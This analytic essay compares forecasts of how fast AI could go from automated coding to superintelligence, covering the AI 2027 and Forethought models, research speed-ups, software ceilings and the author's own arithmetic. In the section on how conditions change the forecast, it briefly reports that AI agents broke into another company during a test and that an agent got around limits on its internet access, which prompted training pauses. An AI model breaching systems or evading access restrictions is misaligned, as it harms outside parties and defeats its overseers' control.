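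The end point also depends on the size of the group, as this table shows (author's arithmetic). The skill column assumes a lognormal distribution in which the best of 1,000 researchers is 3.25 times as good as the median. The last column sets the median researcher's rank equal to the size of the group, as Davidson does.

| Researchers | Top researcher, in standard deviations | SIAR, in standard deviations | Rarity of a person that good | SIAR's skill compared with the median | Distance beyond the top expert, by rank |
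|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 1 in 700 billion | 14 times | 10,000-fold |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10^20 | 34 times | 1 million-fold |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 1 in 3 × 10^28 | 70 times | 100 million-fold |

The rarities differ enormously, but the required skill varies only about fivefold. That difference still means an AI could qualify as a SIAR at a company with 100 researchers and fall well short at one with 10,000 equally talented researchers. Hiring could therefore make the end point harder to reach. The AI Futures Project compares its December SAR with a present-day company, and if the same applies to a SIAR, later hiring would not change the end point.

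Choosing the reference group is harder for ASI, because ASI covers many professions that differ in size and entry standards. The AI Futures Project replaces each profession's actual median with a hypothetical one, which is how good the median person would be if everyone who took the SAT (an American university admissions test) had trained for the job.

This raises the bar in selective professions. Suppose the best physicist is 4.5 standard deviations above the median SAT-taker with training in physics, and the median working physicist is 2.5 above. An ASI would have to be 8.5 standard deviations above that SAT-taker if the working physicist is the baseline, but 13.5 if the SAT-taker is (author's arithmetic, with invented figures). Even with the fix, the bar depends on the best human in each job. The best human at a job few people have ever tried is probably less exceptional than the best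 at a popular one, so an ASI would have less to beat.

### An amount of progress and a ceiling

Forethought avoids these problems by forecasting how much progress happens in a given time, whatever abilities result. Its model still includes a limit, because software can't keep improving forever. The paper puts this limit 6 to 16 OOMs above its starting point, ASARA.

Forethought assumes that a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, so thirty years of learning take about 10^24 operations. Training ASARA might take 10^28, four orders of magnitude more. Since both numbers are very uncertain, the paper allows two to six orders of magnitude of improvement for AI to learn as efficiently as a person.

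It then lists ways to outperform the brain. The largest is more data. A brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses but takes in only about a billion seconds of experience, far less data for its size than developers give to AI models. Correcting this could bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better data might bring a gain of 3 to 300 times, freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100, and a better learning algorithm 3 to 30. Studying only relevant material, extending the differences that already exist between people, and sharing information directly between copies could each bring a further 3 to 10 times. Multiplying these factors gives 4 to 14 OOMs. Forethought cuts the top figure to 10 in case it has counted some gains twice. Adding the first gap gives 6 to 16 OOMs.

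Much of this is guesswork, as the paper says. Five of the OOMs at the high end come from the data argument, which applies a rule for training today's AI models to a brain that may work quite differently. The total is also far larger than any measured gain. The largest gain the paper cites is two OOMs in three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

Other modellers have chosen very different ceilings. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model limits software to 10,000 times today's efficiency, or four orders of magnitude, while Davidson's 2023 model allowed twelve. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Epoch's limit far too low. They see no sign that research taste levels off among the best humans, and they doubt that the best humans happen to be near the maximum. They compare guessing the true limit to wading into the sea and guessing its depth miles from shore.

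A ceiling on software progress could also be much lower for cutting the compute needed to reach a given capability than for raising the capability reached with a given amount of compute. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner notes that 25 OOMs of progress can't mean training a GPT-4-level model with 25 OOMs less compute, since this would leave fewer than ten operations. But better software might give results that today's methods would need 25 OOMs more hardware to match. Forethought's ceiling limits how capable AI can become with a fixed amount of training compute.

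The ceiling determines whether software alone could reach the other forecasters' end points. Forethought very roughly places a SIAR six years of progress above ASARA, and supposes that ASI might take another four. It equates a year of progress with one OOM of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency), and treats every ceiling between 6 and 16 OOMs as equally likely. These assumptions imply about a 40% chance that ASI lies above the ceiling (author's arithmetic).

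AI could still improve after software reached its limit. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson et al., 2025) distinguishes the software feedback loop from others that involve hardware. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software first, where the delays are shortest, and chip production last. A company that had exhausted software improvements might therefore reach ASI with more or better chips, but probably more slowly.

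### From AI research to everything else

A SIAR could be useless at law or accountancy, yet *AI 2027* leaves little time between SIAR and ASI. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates are November 2027 for a SIAR and April 2028 for ASI, five months later. In the scenario, ASI arrives one month after the SIAR. In their simulation, the median gap is 0.16 years, or about two months. This differs from five months because the median gap between two events needn't equal the gap between their median dates. The 80% interval for the gap runs from a few days to more than a century.

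Less than half of the step from SIAR to ASI comes from becoming more general. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this step is 1.25 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR, and they attribute 0.5 of the 1.25 to mastering all the other cognitive tasks. The remaining 0.75 comes from comparing the AI with a whole profession instead of one company's staff (author's arithmetic).

They allow so little for generality because they expect much of an AI's skill at research to transfer to other work, especially if developers train it on tasks designed to teach general skills. Aschenbrenner relies less on transfer. He argues in Situational Awareness that automated researchers could find and fix whatever was stopping AI from doing other jobs. He includes robotics, which he sees mainly as a problem of algorithms, and expects it to cause a delay of a few years at most.

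An objection to fast takeoff may support a short gap. Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI argue that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate most other work first. If they are right, an AI that could do all of AI research would already be close to general. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the abilities are broad, but expect companies to automate research early because they have strong incentives and plenty of data.

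The main reason to expect a longer gap is that skill at designing learning algorithms doesn't supply the data to learn from. Nobody yet has the data on how a new drug affects patients after five years, and a brilliant AI researcher couldn't deduce it from what is already known. Better algorithms can learn more from each example, but Genewein and colleagues note that there is a theoretical limit on how efficiently any intelligent system can learn from data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, also disputes the premise that automating AI development is enough for an intelligence explosion.

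The AI Futures Project's December model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen his forecast a bit, at least if AI-generated data is hard to rely on. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that AI could learn from data it generates by acting in simulations and the real world.

Self-generated data should work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers in seconds, but less well where simulations are inaccurate or results take years to appear. General ability may therefore follow research ability within months in some fields and much later in others. The December definition of ASI makes some allowance for this because it covers only remote work, which excludes most laboratory work and anything that needs a robot, and because the three months of preparation leave some time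 to collect data. Jobs that take AI longer to learn could still delay ASI unless they fell within the exempt 5%.

### Could a test recognise superintelligence?

A test can show that an AI is better than the best human at a task. Measuring how much better is much harder, but most of these end points require it.

Chess is a favourable case because engines can play one another, which extends the rating scale beyond human players. Even so, whether engines qualify depends on the reference group. If the best human is rated 2,850 and the median grandmaster 2,500, the threshold is twice that gap above the best human, or 3,550. The strongest engines are rated around 3,600, though engine and human ratings aren't strictly comparable. If the median is instead a tournament player rated 1,700, the threshold is 5,150, far above any engine (author's arithmetic).

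AI research has no such rating scale. Test designers could give a test to 1,000 researchers, but nobody's score would show what performance at 9.3 standard deviations looks like. Harder tasks are also expensive to create. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo worried that METR would basically have given up on measuring this way by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and test on people. In May 2026, METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

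A company could instead measure how much faster its AI makes progress than unaided humans would. But Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this comparison eventually stops being useful. If an AI makes discoveries that humans would never have made, it is infinitely faster by this measure, and the number no longer measures how capable it is.

The test proposed by Genewein and colleagues would need a control group of tens of thousands of experts for ten years. Problems that whole fields have failed to solve could serve as a rough substitute. AI may already have solved some of these. In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But a few results in mathematics wouldn't show that an AI outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything.

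Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that would be easier to test. Under it, an AI is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans helping. Testers would only need to compare the two results, without knowing how far either was above human level. The authors prefer their other definition, partly because this one sets a higher bar. It could also give false positives, since a mediocre system could pass if its human helpers mostly got in the way.

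Any of these tests would take time. The December definition of ASI allows three months for preparation alone, while the median gap between SIAR and ASI in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation is about two months. If a company started preparing a SIAR for the ASI test as soon as it had built one, it might have a true ASI before the test began.

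## Calendar time and the speed-up of research

The two-month gap between SIAR and ASI comes from dividing the amount of research needed by the speed of that research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers without AI would need 95 years to get from one to the other, and that by then AI would be making research hundreds or thousands of times faster. They calculated the lengths of the earlier stages of takeoff the same way. Their forecast in months therefore depends on guesses about both how much research remains and how fast it goes.

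### Human-only years

The gap in human-only years between a superhuman coder (SC) and the next milestone is the time a company that has built an SC would need to reach that milestone if its staff didn't use the SC for research. This assumes that the company keeps the same number of staff and the same chips, and trains no system with more computation than the SC took. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians are 4 years from SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 95 from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI), or 118 years in total (author's arithmetic).

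The 4-year estimate combines three possibilities. It includes a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR, so the gap is zero, and a 25% chance that the gap is about two years, because people only have to build new training tasks that need no more computation to run than the old ones. In the remaining 60%, the gap is about five years, because the training needs much more computation or a scientific problem has to be solved first.

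The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people will have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and that people would need five more years to reach SAR. That would raise the total by half, from 10 to 15. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice more, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75, which takes about 19 more years. If the step from median researcher to SAR took ten years instead of five, the step from SAR to SIAR would take 60 years under the same rule.

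They estimated the 95 years with the same rule, using a step 1.5 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. They were very unsure of this size, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5 times. Each further step multiplies all the research done so far, so the upper end of the interval for the gap is a million human-only years, which they think is probably too high.

### The research speed-up

A research speed-up of 5 means that software improves as much in one week with AI's help as it would in five weeks without it. In the weeks without help, researchers can't use AI built after 2024 as an assistant, though they may still experiment on it. The comparison also assumes that the human staff kept growing at its past rate, regardless of the company's actual hiring. Otherwise a company could raise its speed-up just by laying off researchers it no longer needed.

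Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much an SC would speed up research by multiplying several guesses. If coding took almost no time, a company could give all its chips to one team at a time, which might make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. It could also speed up research by running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), wasting less computation on bugs (1.2 to 2 times) and testing more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times). They included a reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

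The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for a SAR, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They chose 25 instead, because two methods based on surveys of AI researchers gave 24 and 26. One of those surveys had only five respondents, whose answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 before adjustment. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that if the method that gave 417 overestimates the speed-up for a SAR, it may do so for an SC too.

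The other two speed-ups are extrapolated from survey answers to beyond the human range. The speed-up for a SIAR is 250, which is 25 multiplied by ten, because a SIAR is about ten times as good as the best researcher. The speed-up for ASI is 2,000, which allows for another factor of eight.

Some critics doubt that such speed-ups are possible because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one task takes up 10% of researchers' time and never gets faster, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments, so the company would need fewer of them. This is a good answer to the fixed limit of ten, but the possible speed-up still depends on how much better than people AI can become at choosing experiments. They guess that it could become at least 1,000 times better, though nobody has evidence about this skill beyond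 the human range.

A high speed-up doesn't guarantee fast progress. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an AI that makes research a million times faster but makes very little progress, because it arrives when algorithms are nearly as good as they can be. The takeoff calculation accounts for this by making the later gaps longer in human-only years. In its original forecast of when SC would arrive, the AI Futures Project instead assumed that an AI which doubled research speed would double the growth of software efficiency for as long as people used it. The project corrected this in December 2025 and also lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before SC. Together these changes moved the median forecast for SC about two years later.

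### Turning human-only years into months

The simplest way to convert human-only research time to calendar time is to divide it by the speed-up. At five times the usual speed, three human-only years take three-fifths of a year, as Lifland explained on AXRP. But AI improves during each stage, so dividing by the speed-up at the start gives too long a time. For all three stages together, dividing by the speed-ups at the start gives 23 months, while dividing by those at the end gives 3.4 months (author's arithmetic).

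The answer between these limits depends on how the speed-up rises. Suppose it rises geometrically, so that each equal amount of research multiplies it by the same factor. A gap of D human-only years then takes

D(1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

calendar years, where a is the speed-up at the start of the stage, b is the speed-up at the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. The fourth column of this table shows the result for each stage (author's arithmetic). The fifth converts Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulated medians from years to months.

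| Stage | Human-only years | Research speed-up | Months by the formula | Median months in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The formula matches the simulation for the last two stages. Its result for the first stage is too high because it leaves out the 15% chance that the gap is zero. Including that chance lowers the median gap from 4 human-only years to about 3.4 and reduces the result to 4.0 months, or 0.34 years. The simulated median is 0.3 years, to one decimal place (author's arithmetic).

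This agreement suggests that the simulation raises the speed-up with the amount of research done, as the formula does. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that it interpolates the speed-up "over time", and a footnote adds that the interpolation is exponential. Read literally, this would mean that the speed-up grows by the same factor each calendar month. But the three stages would then take 3.9, 2.3 and 1.4 months (author's arithmetic), and the last two figures are well below the published medians.

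The stage from SC to SAR contains 3% of the human-only years but takes almost half of the calendar time, while the stage from SIAR to ASI contains 80% and takes less than a fifth. By the end, a year of human progress would take about four and a half hours (author's arithmetic). Anything that can't be sped up, such as a training run that lasts for weeks, would therefore lengthen the last stage by the largest proportion.

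Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected research to speed up much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. They estimated 11.5 human-only years between SAR and SIAR, fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but forecast that this stage would take a full calendar year. That implies an average speed-up of about 11, less than half of what Kokotajlo and Lifland expect at the start of the stage. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's speed-ups, 11.5 human-only years would take a little over two months (author's arithmetic).

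Because the formula divides by the speed-up, halving all four speed-ups would double the length of the takeoff, from about 10 months to 20 (author's arithmetic). Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation varies the human-only years but keeps the speed-ups fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about the speed-ups.

### Why the medians don't add up

The formula gives 10.3 months for the whole takeoff, and the three simulated medians add up to about nine months. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for ASI is April 2028, thirteen months after the SC in March 2027 (author's arithmetic).

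All these figures can be right, because the medians of stages don't generally add up to the median of the whole. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 months, and the length of one doesn't affect the other. Each stage has a median of 2 months, but the median for the whole project is 13 months rather than 4, because there is a five in nine chance that at least one stage takes 12 months (author's arithmetic, with invented figures). Compared with the median, a quick stage saves only 1 month, while a slow one adds 10.

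The range of possible lengths for each stage of a takeoff is lopsided in the same way, since each stage could take days or many years. If a slow stage always came with equally slow other stages, the median length of the whole takeoff would equal the sum of the stage medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the stage lengths are only partly correlated, so their median for the whole takeoff is longer than that sum.

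Subtracting median dates can also go wrong in the other direction. On AXRP, Lifland put his median for an automated coder (AC) at 2032 and for TED-AI at 2035, three years later. His median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. His uncertainty about when AC will arrive affects both dates, and the gap between those dates can be mistaken for a forecast of takeoff.

The 80% interval for ASI, from June 2027 to after 2100, is wide mainly because of the stage from SIAR to ASI. That stage alone would last beyond 2100 only if it required more than about 43,000 human-only years (author's arithmetic). The simulation gives this more than a 10% chance, since the stage's 90th percentile is a million human-only years. A reader who remembers only "about a year" misses the possibility that software improvements run out before ASI and nobody reaches it on the same chips.

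### The ratio of successive doublings

Another measure of takeoff is how long the research speed-up takes to double. The ratio of successive doublings is the time one doubling takes divided by the time the previous one took. If the ratio is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how long several doublings would take if the first took one month and the ratio stayed constant (author's arithmetic).

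| Ratio | Six doublings | Twelve doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 9.9 months | 40 months |

*AI 2027* has the speed-up rise from 25 at SAR to 2,000 at ASI, which is slightly more than six doublings. The ratio matters a good deal over that many doublings, and far more over a larger number.

If progress depends only on research labour, the ratio is 2^(1/r − 1), where r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The old model's r was originally 4. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project recalculated it as 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, which gives ratios of 0.64 and 0.78. The project summarises the old model's ratio as about 0.7.

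The December model has a median ratio of 1.2, so in the typical case each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. This ratio covers only improvements in AI's research taste after AI has taken over all AI research, leaving out better coding and additional chips. The AI Futures Project focuses on taste because it expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit how much coders can add. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster in the model, whereas AI with five times better taste gets five times as much from every experiment. METR's simpler model doesn't separate taste from coding, and its author accepts that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model predicts.

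The ratio of 1.2 comes from two opposing effects. With the December medians, making software ten times more efficient requires about 2.07 times as much total research as before, but it improves AI's research taste by a factor of only 1.77 (author's arithmetic). The ratio would be exactly 1 if these two numbers were equal, and it is higher because the required research grows more than research taste improves.

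The ratio varied widely around the median. It was below 1 in 38% of the model's runs and below 0.7, at least as aggressive as in *AI 2027*, in 17%. The model's 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median is a separate result, because it includes the extra chips and coding that the ratio leaves out.

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The new estimate has more evidence behind it than the old one because the project based it on how fast AI has passed through the range of human ability in other fields. But nobody knows whether research taste will follow the same pattern as fields such as chess.

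After seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, Lifland expected taste to improve about 10% faster than he had before, and raised his estimate of the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7 times to 4, the AI Futures Project reported in August 2026. With the rest of the December calculation unchanged, his ratio would fall back slightly, to about 1.07. Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, expect taste to improve faster than Lifland does, and their estimates would give about 0.89 and 0.92 (author's arithmetic). So the three forecasters, who use the same model, disagree on whether improvements in taste alone would make research accelerate.

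### From automated coder to superintelligence

A ratio above 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because compute and coding also contribute. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published these chances for the time from AC to ASI, using Lifland's settings.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model output | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

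Lifland adjusted the results because the model omits factors that he thinks would speed up takeoff. AI could help design and manufacture chips, and eventually automate much of the economy. A company with a vast supply of AI labour could also turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Most of the probability he adds falls between one and three years, since factories take longer to change than software. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model probably make its takeoffs too fast, but that these omissions matter more.

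The adjustment changes the headline forecast considerably. In the model's output, a takeoff of more than three years is more likely than not. Lifland told AXRP that his personal median was about two years, with an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps more. Both forecasts measure takeoff from AC, not from SC as *AI 2027* does. Kokotajlo also moves some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, and the model settings he starts from already produce faster takeoffs.

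The AI Futures Project revised the forecasts twice in the following months. In April 2026 it reported that small changes to Kokotajlo's settings had made his takeoff slightly faster. Both forecasters' medians for AC also moved about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved by a similar amount, so the shift was mostly in when takeoff starts.

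In August the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading company's training runs. A new algorithm makes AI more capable only after the company has trained a model with it, and the earlier version of the forecast left out this delay. The change made takeoff somewhat slower in both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts and reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff.

Halstead went further in his personal forecast of the time from AC to TED-AI. In a quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months, to allow for slow steps that may be missing from the model. He also capped each simulation at two years, five years or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, because automated chip production would probably shorten the longest takeoffs. At most half of his takeoffs could therefore last more than five years (author's arithmetic). He chose these round numbers by judgement,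 and they affect the tails of the forecast more than any measurement does.

### How the conditions change the months

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the company gets no more computing power after SC. This assumption matters little if takeoff lasts a few months, because new data centres take longer than that to build, but in a slow takeoff it can matter more than anything else. At the speed-ups above, a gap of a million human-only years would take about 1,700 calendar years (author's arithmetic), and companies would get new chips in that time. The December model lets compute grow, so a company that runs out of easy software improvements can still reach ASI with more hardware. According to the AI Futures Project, this is why the new model assigns lower probability than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

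Lifland told AXRP that he expects growth in compute and in the number of human researchers to slow a lot in the 2030s. If that happens, new chips would contribute less to a takeoff that begins then than to an earlier one.

**Start date.** *AI 2027*'s year-long takeoff assumes that SC arrives in March 2027. In the December model, takeoff tends to be faster when SC arrives early, because some settings make automation more powerful both before and after SC, and runs with an early SC are more likely to have those settings. The ratio of successive doublings is lower than *AI 2027*'s in 35% of the runs where SC arrives in 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. Someone who expects SC in 2035 therefore can't get a date for ASI by adding *AI 2027*'s one year.

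Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right about this. He suggests a late takeoff might be extremely fast, since companies would have accumulated enormous amounts of compute by then. The methods that first crossed the threshold might also be inefficient, which would leave plenty of room for quick improvement. The model's correlation depends on assumptions about unseen systems, so it is weak evidence against his suggestion.

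Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of any change between the older and newer dates could therefore come from forecasters answering a different question.

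The condition already does not match what companies do. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It also kept on hold until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That month Anthropic also said that it had paused some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

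These pauses were short, and a company can keep doing some research while it isn't training its largest models. Two weeks would be about 5% of a ten-month takeoff. A complete two-week halt would cause a two-week delay at any stage, but it would hold back far more research late in a takeoff than early on. The amount held back would be about ten weeks of human-only progress at SC and about 77 years of it near ASI (author's arithmetic).

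Governments could cause much longer delays. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends but doesn't predict, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

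## Effective compute and years of progress

A ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040* changes every forecast measured in months, even if AI still needs just as much progress to become superintelligent. Some forecasters avoid this problem by estimating the amount of progress, either in effective compute or in the years it would have taken at the recent pace. Both units depend on how fast AI has been improving, and estimates of that vary widely.

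### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations. A year later it trains another with 4 × 10^26, using algorithms that need a third as many operations for the same result. The old algorithms would have needed 12 × 10^26 operations to produce a model as good as the new one. Effective compute has therefore grown 12-fold, although the company used only four times as much computation.

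Because the gains multiply, forecasters usually convert them to orders of magnitude (OOMs) and add those. In this example, the extra computation contributed 0.6 OOMs and the better algorithms 0.5, for a total of about 1.1.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the real growth rate by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending on chips and 3 for better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute for the largest models is growing about 5 times a year and cites a gain of 2 to 6 times from algorithms, which together would make 10 to 30 times (author's arithmetic). Greenblatt (2025) uses about 15 times in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

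### Years of progress

Forethought uses a growth rate of ten times a year for effective compute, so one of its years of progress is one order of magnitude (OOM). It attributes half of that OOM to software and half to compute, so each contributes a factor of about 3.2 a year (author's arithmetic).

Forethought's scenario holds compute constant, so all progress has to come from software, which previously supplied half of it. Three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. To achieve this in one year, a company would have to improve its software six times as fast as before, not three. If its stock of chips kept growing at the old rate, the chips would contribute half a year of progress, and software would have to improve only five times as fast (author's arithmetic).

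The same conversion applies to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. *Situational Awareness* puts recent growth at about 0.5 OOMs a year from compute and another 0.5 from algorithms. A decade of algorithmic progress is therefore about 5 OOMs, or about five years of progress in Forethought's units, which combine both sources. Forethought gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten, so its chance for Aschenbrenner's forecast must be between about 20% and 60%.

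This conversion may be a little low because Situational Awareness counts "unhobbling" separately from the 0.5 OOMs. Unhobbling covers improvements such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can work on its own, and Forethought includes most of these in software. If automated researchers also produced a decade's worth of unhobbling within the year, the total would be more than five years.

### Forethought's model

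Forethought's model follows the level of AI software, S, over time. It has three equations:

rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

R is research effort, which combines researchers' labour, L, with the compute available for experiments, C. L rises in proportion to S because AI does all the research, while C stays constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The constants a, b, c and d set the starting speed.

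With C fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Forethought's median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which makes the exponent 0.05. Each doubling of software then raises its growth rate by about 3.5% (author's arithmetic). The returns to research, r, equal λα/β, and the returns to parallel labour, p, equal λα.

The simulations draw four numbers at random from these ranges:

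| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Years of progress left before the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The first three distributions are log-uniform, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Forethought collected estimates of this speed-up: 10 and 28 from two ways of questioning AI researchers, 21 from a survey about working with less compute, and 15 from the model's own equations. It chose a median of 8, below all of them, partly because weaker AI systems would have found the easy improvements before ASARA (AI that fully automates AI research) arrived.

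In 57% of the simulations, software alone brings three or more years of progress within a year, and in 41% it does so within four months. It brings ten or more years of progress within a year in 18% of simulations and within four months in 12%. Forethought rounds all of these to one significant figure and says it doesn't have much faith in the specific numbers.

A reader of the paper worked out roughly where the 60% comes from. If r is exactly 1, software keeps growing at its initial speed, so fitting three years of progress into one year requires a speed-up of more than 6. The median speed-up is a bit above 6 and the median r is a bit above 1, so that much progress in a year is a bit more likely than not. In Forethought's distributions, the speed-up has a 60% chance of exceeding 6, and r has a 58% chance of exceeding 1 (author's arithmetic).

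Neither condition is strictly necessary, because a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, six years of software progress is 24 doublings. With a speed-up of 8 and p at its median, those doublings take about six months if r stays at 1.2, nine months if it stays at 1, and 17 months if it stays at 0.8 (author's arithmetic).

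The ceiling on software matters more for the 20% figure. If r stayed at 1.2 instead of falling as software nears the ceiling, ten years of progress would take about ten months (author's arithmetic). When the same reader removed the ceiling, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 60%. When the reader kept the ceiling but held r constant until software reached it, the chance was 33%. One of the paper's authors agreed with this analysis and added a reason to expect less progress: even if r starts well above 1, it could drop below 1 after a few OOMs, long before software gets near any ultimate limit.

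### What a doubling of software means

The three-month doubling time measures software in parallel workers rather than training efficiency. Software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, meaning that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves in that time. It shortens the doubling time to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, then halves it to three months to convert it to parallel workers.

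Doubling training efficiency is worth more than one doubling of the AI workforce. A company can train an equally capable model that needs less compute to run, and so run more copies, or it can use the saved compute to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5; Forethought uses 2.

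An OOM of software can therefore mean two quite different amounts of progress (author's arithmetic):

| Unit | Recent doubling time | Time for one OOM at that pace | Three years of progress from software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | 6 months | 20 months | 12 doublings, or 3.6 OOMs |
| Parallel workers | 3 months | 10 months | 24 doublings, or 7.2 OOMs |

Even the first row doesn't exactly match Forethought's headline of 3 OOMs for three years, which is a factor of 10 per year. If training efficiency doubles twice a year and accounts for half of progress, effective compute doubles four times a year. That is a factor of 16 per year, close to Greenblatt's 15.

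The choice of unit also affects r. Forethought starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, measured in training efficiency, and doubles it to 2.8 to convert the unit to parallel workers. It raises this to 4 to account for improvements made after training, then cuts it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. It cuts r again to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new, larger hardware on which to find improvements, and finally to 1.2 because it expects progress to get harder by 2030. Without the conversion to parallel workers, the final figure would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating (author's arithmetic).

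The factor of 2 is open to doubt. In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors calculated that it implied research about 4 times faster for each OOM of effective compute. A new calculation, from a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's estimates, gave a speedup of only 2.2 times. That author thought the figure could be higher, since Greenblatt assumes a company uses some of each OOM for extra copies and speed. With the other medians unchanged, a speedup of 2.2 would lower r from 1.2 to somewhere between 0.7 and 1, depending on whether that figure already includes the benefit of cheaper copies (author's arithmetic).

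A deeper objection is that extra workers, however many, may not be able to replace a more capable one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that models like Forethought's imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model's author accepts that no crowd of average people could match a genius, but replies that the model doesn't require this. It estimates how many extra workers would match a slight improvement in ability, then assumes that each further improvement helps by the same proportion. This works if improvements in ability keep helping at the same rate far beyond the human range.

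Tadepalli instead separates AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do) from its efficiency (how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute). Improving efficiency alone leaves research held up by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks. Progress therefore accelerates on fixed compute only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

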